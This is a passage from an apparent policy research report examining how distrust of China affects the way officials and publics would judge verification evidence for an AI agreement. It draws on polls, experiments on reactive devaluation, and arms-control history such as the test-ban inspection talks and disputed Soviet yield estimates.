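The gap appeared in all four fields the researchers tested: batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science. It was about the same among scientists who had worked with colleagues in China, and it persisted among Asian scientists, so unfamiliarity does not seem to explain it. About 4.5 per cent of the scientists who received an invitation completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to make the sample more representative, but people with strong views on China may have been keener to take part, and weighting cannot fully correct for that.

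These answers do not show that anyone thought worse of the science, because a scientist could consider the two proposals equally good and still worry about what the Chinese partner's government might do with the results. Some of the gap may also reflect special confidence in Germans, since Germany is a close ally. A comparison with a neutral country would probably have produced a smaller gap.

Most people who were wary of the Chinese partner asked for safeguards and did not reject the project. Scientists' most common conditions were that the partner should have no military ties (53 per cent) and that nobody should be able to use the results for surveillance (49 per cent). About 35 per cent asked for such conditions when the partner was German. If officials behaved the same way over AI, their distrust would show up mainly as demands for more access and more checks, which would be easier to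 negotiate over than outright disbelief. But a rival could reasonably see a growing list of conditions as a polite refusal, especially if no answers would ever satisfy the officials.

The safeguards may also lack any consistent standard. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, a brief from the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, points out that scientists have no training in assessing national security risks but seem to apply security conditions of their own. Technical staff in an AI inspectorate might do something similar, for example by asking for a second set of power readings from a Chinese site when one had been enough elsewhere. Written rules on how much evidence each kind of site must supply would make such differences visible.

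### Whether officials would react like the public

Most experiments on foreign policy use ordinary citizens, because officials are few and busy. This is a smaller weakness than it may seem, because political scientists overstate the differences in how political elites and the public make decisions, as Kertzer found in a 2022 review of 162 pairs of results from the same experiments run on both groups. The policymakers in Lin and Ralston's study did start out more worried about China than the public, but people with different starting opinions may still respond to evidence in the same way.

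Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) tested how members of the Israeli parliament judge a state's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm in a conflict. Costly signals influenced the politicians as well as the public. How credible a politician found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. This resembles the split in the Iran experiment, although a signal of resolve is closer to a threat than to a reassurance. If the result also holds for verification evidence, a government could not expect even its most experienced officials to judge that evidence independently of their general outlook.

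Officials also work in groups. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve. The groups began with significantly higher estimates and changed them less in response to new information. A committee assessing a rival's compliance might likewise form a first impression that later clean reports would hardly change. Kertzer and others had also published three group experiments in 2022, in which discussion did not significantly reduce reactive devaluation or the other biases they tested, and groups with more varied members did no better.

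As a simple precaution, each member could write down an estimate of the probability of cheating before the discussion starts. The chair could then see how far the group had moved from those estimates.

Overconfidence may mislead even an official who handles evidence fairly. Lin and Ralston cite research by Jeffrey Friedman on national security officials. When these officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 58 per cent of the time. The statements were not about arms-control violations, but similar overconfidence would affect how an official reads a clean report. With the monitor that catches 90 per cent of violations and raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time, an official who began with a 90 per cent estimate of cheating should lower it to 49 per cent after a clean report. One who began at 58 per cent should lower it to 13 per cent. Both would be applying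 Bayes' rule correctly, yet the first would still think the rival about as likely as not to be cheating.

Officials may also misjudge the public they have to persuade. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and colleagues found that American foreign policy elites underestimate how much the public responds to the views of international organisations. A government with a clean report from an international inspectorate might therefore do too little to emphasise who wrote it. Experiments by Tyler Jost and Kertzer (2024) found that when an American president's advisers disagree, the public defers heavily to those with military credentials, even on non-military matters. In a public dispute over Chinese compute accounts, people might defer to a general over an engineer who understood the sensors.

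Real disputes also come with far more context than an experiment provides. In 2023, Kertzer and four colleagues tested how the design of experiments affects their results. Presenting a situation as openly hypothetical made little difference, but adding detail to it weakened the effects. A similar offer made during a noisy political argument would therefore probably raise trust by less than the two points found after Iran's offer of inspections.

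### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how people interpret monitoring data about a rival's AI work. The closest experiments used Iran's offers, reports that Iran had complied, and statements about Chinese investment in Africa. Based on their results, inspections would probably reassure many people but have less effect on the most distrustful. These experiments provide little evidence about how anyone would interpret imperfect records from a data centre.

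To test how distrust affects the assessment of evidence, researchers could tell participants that a network of power sensors catches 90 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. They could then show them one of three results from a data centre: a clean report, an alarm, or accounts that leave 5 per cent of the site's computing capacity unexplained. Half the participants would be told the site was in China and half that it was in Germany. People would probably start with a higher estimate of cheating for China, so the researchers would need to ask for that estimate before showing the result, then compare how much each result changed the estimated odds of cheating, as a multiple, in the two groups. They could also test for selective acceptance by asking participants afterwards how accurate they thought the sensors were.

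Recruiting enough policymakers or analysts would be difficult. Suppose estimates of cheating typically vary by 25 percentage points around the average. To have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, researchers would need about 400 people in each, or 2,400 across all six. They could easily recruit that many members of the public. But a sample of 255 policymakers, the number Lin and Ralston reached, would put only about 42 in each group, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Governments have more analysts than outside researchers are likely to recruit, and could run the same test on them before an agreement came into force.

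## What publics think of AI agreements and of the rival's word

Most Americans want limits on AI, and most also doubt that China would keep an agreement to limit it. Pollsters have found both opinions in a single sample of voters, so many people must hold both. The two views are compatible, because someone who expects cheating may still want a treaty, especially one with inspections. No poll appears to have asked how people would react to an inspection report on a rival's AI work, and few polls have covered China.

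### Support for a treaty with inspections

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The treaty would require member countries to disclose how their weapons used AI and let a UN agency inspect them. After reading arguments on both sides, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for such a treaty and 26 per cent did not. Support was 75 per cent among Republicans, 77 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among independents.

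One argument against the treaty was that countries which signed it and then violated it would gain an advantage over those that obeyed, and 60 per cent of participants found this argument convincing. Only 26 per cent opposed the treaty, so at least 34 per cent must have found the argument convincing and backed the treaty anyway. However, the argument also included the claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and would keep soldiers safer, so some of these people may not have been thinking about cheating.

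Support was 81 per cent in the team's earlier survey, in March 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The fall is larger than the later survey's 3-point margin of error, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

The questionnaire may have made the treaty look easier to enforce than it would be. It compared the proposal with existing treaties on nuclear and biochemical weapons but did not mention how hard it is to inspect software, so participants endorsed inspections without being told how much inspectors might miss.

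The description also named no rival, but a majority still seems to support limits when a question names China. In a November 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, 59 per cent of American voters supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20 per cent did not (cited in Corvino and Li, 2024, *Survey*).

### How many people distrust Beijing's promises

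The most direct question about China's word appears in *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), from America's New Majority Project. The Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates ran the poll with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, surveying 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024.

The pollsters asked how much trust people had in the Chinese Communist Party "to comply with potential international agreements" limiting AI development. Seventy-four per cent had no trust, 14 per cent had some, 4 per cent had a great deal and 9 per cent didn't know. According to the summary from America's New Majority Project, 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats expressed distrust.

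The wording probably raised the figure. People who had a little trust in China had to choose between "somewhat trust" and "no trust". The question named the Communist Party, which many Americans presumably like less than they like China. It also followed a question about the danger of China becoming the world leader in AI, and it didn't mention monitoring, so people were judging a promise alone. Still, fewer than one in five expressed any trust, and milder wording probably wouldn't have made that a majority.

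Earlier in the same poll, 66 per cent said they preferred policies that limit AI development over policies that let Americans develop it as quickly as possible. At least 40 per cent of the sample must therefore have wanted limits and had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to accept them faithfully. But the limits in that question applied to Americans, and people may want their own country's companies controlled whatever China does.

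No later poll appears to have repeated the question about compliance. The nearest equivalent is a March 2025 survey in which the non-partisan Pew Research Center asked 3,605 Americans whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Thirteen per cent trusted China to do so and 76 per cent did not (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Pew recruits participants by drawing home addresses at random, so this sample is likely to be more representative than one made up of people who volunteer for online surveys.

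Regulating companies well is different from keeping a promise to a rival, though. A government could regulate its companies strictly but exempt its army, or it could keep every promise to Washington while letting its companies do anything the agreement allows.

People also seem to answer such questions from their general opinion of a country. In Turkey, 55 per cent of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. The gap was wider for the United States, at 57 to 12 per cent. China began regulating AI in 2021 and was early to develop detailed rules, as Corvino and Li point out, but probably few of the Americans who distrusted it were assessing those rules. If people judged a compliance report in the same way, they would be relying on their opinion of China rather than on the report's evidence about a data centre.

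Americans' general opinion of China has recently improved. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports annual surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), Americans gave China an average of 26 in August 2024, the lowest result the Council had recorded, and 39 in July 2026. By then, 57 per cent favoured friendly cooperation with China and 40 per cent preferred to limit its power. Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement were an exception, with 63 per cent preferring to limit China's power.

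The poll on compliance was therefore taken when American opinion of China was close to its lowest point, and a new one might find less distrust. Australian opinion of China has also improved. The share of Australians who trust China to act responsibly in the world rose eight points in a year to 28 per cent in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China*. That was only three points lower than the share who trust the United States.

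Warmer feelings may not help much if people still see a motive for cheating. NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reported that almost eight in ten Americans thought China wanted to be the dominant world leader, and 58 per cent called it a rival or an adversary. But by 56 to 29 per cent, they saw the threat as more economic than military. Someone who sees the threat this way might expect China to cheat on a limit that held back its technology companies but comply with one on autonomous weapons, so a single question about "AI agreements" may hide a lot of variation in how far people trust China to comply.

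### What "no trust" leaves open

A poll that measures only whether people expect a rival to cheat cannot show how they would respond to a report that found no violations. The experiments on Iran came closer, since they told people about inspections and then measured their trust.

Two voters might tell a pollster that they have no trust in China, even though one puts the chance of cheating at 60 per cent and the other at 99 per cent. Suppose both accept a clean report from a monitor that catches 90 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no violation. By Bayes' rule, the first should lower the estimate to about 14 per cent and the second to about 91 per cent. The second voter can therefore accept the evidence and still be almost certain that China is cheating.

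Pollsters get more moderate answers when they ask for probabilities. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 report by the AI policy research group GovAI, Americans estimated how likely the two countries were to be able to cooperate on various problems with AI. The average estimates ranged from 40 per cent, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy, to 48 per cent, for making AI systems follow human values. These estimates are older than the poll on compliance and cover cooperation in general, so the two are not strictly comparable. But the estimates suggest that some people who choose "no trust" from a short list would not say that cheating is certain.

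Supporting a treaty is just as poor a guide to how someone would judge evidence. During the Cold War, too, many Americans backed arms treaties with Moscow even though they expected the Soviets to cheat. Some supporters may count on inspectors or spy satellites to catch violations in time. Others may think a treaty the rival partly obeys is better than none.

Many people also fear AI itself. A voter who thinks American AI is the main danger to Americans may see a gain from restraint even if China cheats. No estimate of cheating would give that voter a reason to reject an agreement, and a report that found no cheating would not change their support. A pollster who saw no change in support after such a report might wrongly conclude that people had ignored it.

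People risk nothing by telling a pollster whom they trust, so their answers may not predict what they do, either. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* points out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chat program in January 2025, it became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores. Downloading a free app, though, risks far less than relying on a rival's promise about weapons.

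### When a limit might mean falling behind

In the autumn of 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but just under half said the same about competing with China. In the spring, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

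People may rank competition below safety and still be unwilling to stop competing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if it has a comfortable lead or China slows down too.

Few Americans share President Trump's estimate that the United States leads China in AI by a year or more. In June 2026, 36 per cent believed that China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent believed that the United States was, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure, according to the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). To people who think China is ahead, an agreement that kept both countries at their current levels of AI might look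 like a way to preserve China's advantage, even if every inspection found that China had complied.

How much fear of falling behind reduces support for limits depends heavily on the question asked. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, 63 per cent saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but respondents split over whether slowing down to reduce the risk was acceptable if America might fall behind (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). When the same poll asked about pausing development, 44 per cent of people on the right and 58 per cent of those on the left supported it (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026).

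Two other polls found clear majorities for caution. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey of 2,702 voters by the polling company Change Research. Most preferred stricter regulation even when told it might give China the lead. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

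| Poll | Choice | For restraint (%) | For speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 80 | 20 |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Limits on development, or development as quickly as possible | 66 | 19 |
| The same poll, after questions about China | The same choice | 50 | 33 |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce the risks, or continued development | 48 | 31 |

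The Fox News question drew the largest majority even though it mentioned China, probably because a "careful approach" sounds sensible and doesn't commit anyone to giving up anything specific. A pause is a definite sacrifice, and it drew the least support. An agreement with China would be more like a pause, so the eight-in-ten support for a careful approach is weak evidence of how many people would accept an agreement.

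Voters in the 2024 poll answered the same question before and after the questions about China. The results by generation suggest which voters changed their minds.

| Generation | Some or a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party (%) | No trust (%) | Wanted the fastest development at first (%) | Wanted it after the China questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 6 | 89 | 14 | 30 |
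| Generation X | 12 | 83 | 16 | 36 |
| Millennials | 23 | 65 | 25 | 33 |
| Generation Z | 49 | 30 | 34 | 35 |

The two oldest groups trusted the party least and moved furthest towards rapid development, while Generation Z trusted it most and hardly moved. Distrust could explain why a reminder about China moved older voters more, but older Americans also care more about being ahead. In Pew's 2026 survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 or over thought American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. The older voters may have changed their answers because they wanted to win, whether or not they expected China to cheat. The pollsters also had no comparison group that answered twice without the questions about China, so those questions may not have caused all of the shift.

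Politicians who warn about Chinese cheating can evidently weaken support for restraint, but after those few questions half the voters still preferred limits, while a third wanted the fastest development.

### Whom people would trust to check

If Americans trust neither Beijing nor their own politicians on AI, a report that China has complied with an agreement may need to come from someone else. Poushter and colleagues found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in 2025, while 47 per cent did not. With a Republican in the White House, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted it to do so, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject. A president who announced that China had complied would therefore face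 listeners who distrust the White House as well as those who distrust China.

Americans seem to trust international bodies more than foreign governments to manage AI. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage powerful AI systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, a private company, a partnership between government and business, a multinational partnership, or no oversight. They preferred the two kinds of partnership, although they had earlier rated American dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably.

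The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, obtained a similar result. When it asked who should decide how highly capable AI develops, international scientific organisations were among the top choices, ahead of the technology companies building it. The Fox News poll offered no international option, and voters divided almost evenly among the industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent). A poll that lists only domestic bodies may miss that many people would choose an international one.

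These results are encouraging for an international inspectorate, but they concern the management of AI systems in general. Nobody in these surveys had to decide whether to believe an international body that cleared China of cheating. Such a body would probably have Chinese members if China had agreed to its inspections, and some people who favor a multinational partnership might like it less once they learned this. A survey could test this by describing the same inspectorate to everyone but varying which countries' inspectors had signed the report.

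The most trusted overseer also differs from country to country. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Americans were almost evenly divided on the EU, with 43 per cent trusting it and 40 per cent not. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, while only 7 per cent in Japan trusted it. An inspectorate that satisfied Americans might well be less credible elsewhere, which would matter if the United States and China made an agreement that other states joined later.

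### Distrust and support for military AI

Distrust of a rival could also weaken support for limits by making people want AI weapons for their own country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined this in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

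Other things being equal, trust in China made no clear difference to support for military AI in any of the nine countries. Distrust of Russia went with slightly greater support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. If that relationship holds across the whole scale, support in those countries would be only about 0.3 points higher among people with no trust in Russia than among people with complete trust.

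Broader attitudes mattered much more. By the same calculation, support would be about one point higher at the most hawkish end of the scale than at the most dovish, and 2.7 points higher among people with the highest opinion of AI's benefits than among those with the lowest. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see the technology as too powerful to leave to others, which would be an ordinary citizen's version of the security dilemma. Their data cannot confirm this because they surveyed each person only once.

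People can also support both military AI and an agreement to limit it. In GovAI's survey, Americans on average weakly agreed that their country should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. A state that arms while it negotiates may worry its rival, but many of its own citizens would see no inconsistency.

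GovAI also tested whether messages could change these opinions. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

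Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, which was a 27 per cent fall in agreement that America should spend more on military AI. None of the articles clearly raised support for cooperation. The Musk result could also be a false positive. Three articles and two opinions make six comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual statistical threshold would be about one in four. It is also odd that the Hawking version, which gave the same warning of war, had so little effect.

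If the result is sound, people can become less keen on an arms race without becoming more willing to rely on China. GovAI's articles didn't discuss whether China would keep its word, so they gave readers no reason to expect cooperation to succeed. The experiment is several years old, and both the technology and relations between the two countries have changed a great deal since.

### Chinese opinion

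An agreement would also require Chinese officials, and perhaps Chinese citizens, to believe evidence about American AI. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates go on to influential positions. Nearly 61 per cent thought AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and about 26 per cent thought it would.

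The students were less keen on stopping. When asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 43 per cent were against it and 35 per cent were in favour. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question the year before, about six in ten were in favour. The difference may come from how dangerous people think AI is, since 80 per cent of the students expected it to do more good than harm and only 17 per cent saw it as a possible threat to humanity's survival. People who see little danger in AI have less to gain from an agreement, so they have more reason to refuse one if they suspect the other side of cheating.

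Students at two elite universities are not a representative sample of the Chinese public, and they may not have felt free to answer honestly. Their answers were anonymous, but they had to supply an identifier from the messaging app WeChat to be paid. Corvino and Li note that the answers on cooperation and on government regulation, the two most political subjects in the survey, matched the Chinese government's position. The survey could not distinguish sincere agreement with that position from caution.

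The nine-country survey reached a wider group of 1,000 people in China. They were more accepting of military AI than people in most of the other countries, but they too gave their lowest rating to a system that kills without human involvement, which hints at some public sympathy for a ban on such weapons. Jungherr and colleagues also asked how far participants trusted the United States to behave responsibly in the world, but only as a possible explanation for their views on military AI. No published survey appears to have asked Chinese people whether they would expect Washington to cheat on an AI agreement, or whether a clean report from American data centres would change their minds.

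## How governments judged disputed evidence in earlier arms control

Polls measure what people expect of a rival, but officials decide whether it has broken an agreement. They have had to do so many times for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in several well-known disputes later evidence showed who had interpreted the data correctly. None of these disputes involved AI, so any lessons for AI must be inferred from other weapons.

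### From raw data to an official finding

A government usually takes four steps to reach a finding that a rival has cheated. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. To check Soviet compliance, the United States first collected seismometer recordings of the ground waves from each Soviet test. Technical analysts used the size of the waves to estimate the explosion's *yield*, or force. Intelligence agencies then judged whether the estimate and everything else they knew pointed to a violation. Finally, the president and senior officials decided whether to announce a violation and how to respond.

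People lose sight of some of the uncertainty at each step as an estimate moves from scientists to political leaders. A seismologist knows how much an estimate depends on the formula behind it, but a president may see only the words "likely violation".

Politicians can also interfere with the earlier steps. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts claims that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, pressed analysts for figures that would help him negotiate with Moscow. A former White House staff member described having to make sure that Soviet proposals on submarines fell in the middle of the American estimates. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* recalls President Clinton admitting in 1998 that laws requiring automatic sanctions pressured officials to "fudge"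 the facts about who was spreading missile and nuclear technology. In both cases the pressure favoured the foreign government, so political interference does not always make a rival look worse.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), experts from both sides concluded in 1958 that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But the experts could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of some unexplained events.

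Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and American diplomatic records trace how the two sides' numbers changed.

| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Up to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a treaty that left out underground tests | None |

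The American figure for annual inspections began as a rule of thumb. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that the United States wanted to inspect one in five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year on their territory, which gave 12 inspections, while American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20. Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation, lowered the number to between eight and ten because detection had improved. He also objected to accepting only two or three, because he thought the United States would never want to use its last inspection of the year and, after using one, would face a great debate about whether it could use the others.

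Suppose there were 60 unidentified events in a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and recognised a test whenever they visited one. The chance of catching at least one test would be 23 per cent with three inspections and 47 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, but they might also have missed the evidence on the ground.

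The difference between three and seven inspections was therefore substantial, but the calculation cannot show which number was enough. SIPRI notes that some people demand a 90 per cent chance of detection, while others think 30 per cent would deter a cheat. In this example, the first group would need 22 inspections and the second would need four. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and expects similar arguments over how large an undeclared AI training run a monitor must be able to detect.

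The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials disagreed about a nuclear test ban. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted that a ban carried some risk but thought the risk without one was greater. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, doubted that the United States could verify a ban on underground tests. They also believed that it needed to keep testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons, so better seismometers would have addressed only one of their objections.

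The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments that were trying to bring in spies. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". His concern is an example of the conflict between assurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections on 15 July 1963. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, which both superpowers continued.

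The technical evidence also proved better than the sceptics believed. During the negotiations, American officials introduced new data suggesting that the 1958 experts had badly underestimated the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that this was a mistake. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as American officials had wanted in 1963. But diplomats did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the US Senate later rejected it.

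Gallagher (1990) argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that governments agree on verification when the most influential people on each side want an agreement and think that workable verification would not cost too much. They fail partly because rivals usually verify in an adversarial way, which creates temptations to cheat and to spy, and partly because opponents of arms control deliberately make the problem harder. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily.

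Opponents of a test ban could point to real technical doubts. Daley, drawing on Gallagher's work, gives the example of *cavity decoupling*, in which a state sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the ground waves. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents assumed favourable geology and skilful construction, while supporters stressed how difficult the work would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Because each side selected true facts, an observer could not tell from the facts alone whether an opponent was worried about cheating or simply wanted to keep testing.

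### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

After 1969, when the superpowers began negotiating limits on weapons that mattered more to them, American officials needed a standard for how much verification was enough. Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter asked for "adequate" verification, meaning that American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, in time for the United States to respond. The Reagan administration replaced the word with "effective", and SIPRI took the change as a sign that the government would demand more.

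The two definitions were more alike than the terms suggest. The New Atlantis (2010) quotes Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, explaining "effective" in the 1980s. His definition also required the United States to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, the secretary of state, later added a requirement to be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

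SIPRI divides American opinion into three schools, which explains why people could use the same word and still disagree. The last column of the table shows how each school would reason about a clean report.

| School | Violations that matter | What a clean report would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Those large enough to affect the military balance | That there is probably no dangerous violation, if the monitor could have detected one |
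| Legalistic | All of them, because small ones reveal bad faith or test the other side's resolve | Little, unless the monitor could also have detected small violations |
| Metaphysical | All of them, and even compliance may be sinister | Nothing, because the rival may have hidden the violation |

The third school's motto was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI objects that this is true by definition. It would also be true of a state that had hidden nothing, so it is not evidence that a particular rival is cheating.

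A senator who held this view once told Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, that Mrs Brown might be suspicious if her husband came home and said he was "adequately faithful". Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. The serious point behind the joke was that a senator who rejects an imperfect agreement still has to live with an unrestricted rival, usually with less information about it.

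A standard that satisfies military planners may be politically impossible. SIPRI describes a proposal to ban production of the explosive material for nuclear weapons. The ban would have counted as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. One per cent a year might hardly affect the military balance, but it was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown expected any president who accepted such a margin to read about it on the front page of the *New York Times*.

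The same difficulty could arise with AI chips. A system that accounted for 99 per cent of the 20.2 million most advanced chips would miss 202,000. If each performed like an H100, in about three and a half hours they could together carry out 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training.

People may also judge verification more or less strictly depending on who negotiated the agreement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms control, complained that many Republican senators held President Obama's New START treaty of 2010 to a stricter verification standard than President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002. That may have been partisanship, but the senators had at least one good reason to ask for more in 2010, because inspections under an older treaty, which were still running in 2002, had ended.

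### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit shows how a technical error can look like a rival's dishonesty. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground test from the magnitude of its waves, using a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. They find the constants *a* and *b* from explosions whose yields they already know. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but the rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The same explosion therefore produces a stronger signal from Kazakhstan. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula there would overestimate the yield.

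For example, if *b* is 0.8 and the geology adds 0.3 to the magnitude, the yield estimate will be about 2.4 times too high. A Soviet test at exactly 150 kilotons would then appear to exceed 350. The Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such claims on a failure to properly account for differences between the two test sites. After seismologists corrected for geology, the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union would have had little reason to stop there so consistently if it had been ignoring the limit.

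Critics' second argument against the treaty did not depend on this mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported their view that the United States could not verify the limit because its estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test at 150 kilotons would occasionally look like 300. That was a fair description of the estimates, but the uncertainty weakened the accusations as well as the case for the treaty. Suppose 95 per cent of estimates fell between half and twice the true yield. A country that tested 20 times at exactly 150 kilotons would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one estimate above 300, despite complying every time.

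Random errors like these average out over many tests, but an error in the formula shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more Soviet tests would have made American analysts more confident of the wrong answer. An AI inspectorate could repeat the mistake if it underestimated how much of a chip's work is repeating earlier calculations. Every honest developer whose training involved such repetition would then seem to have trained a larger model than it had declared.

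Why the error lasted so long is more disputed. According to *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the accusations were known to be false from the start, because the right procedures had appeared in the scientific literature before the treaty was negotiated. Their publication shows that officials could have known the accusations were false, but not that they did know. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) makes the more limited charge that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and then presented it as a fatal flaw. On this account, the error began with the instrument and lasted because it was politically useful.

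The two governments renegotiated the treaty's verification arrangements, and the new procedures changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. They also measured tests together, which gave them better data on the disputed geology. Panofsky judged in *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban* that the protocols signed in 1990 met the standard of adequate or effective verification, though carrying them out would cost a significant fraction of what a nuclear test costs. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

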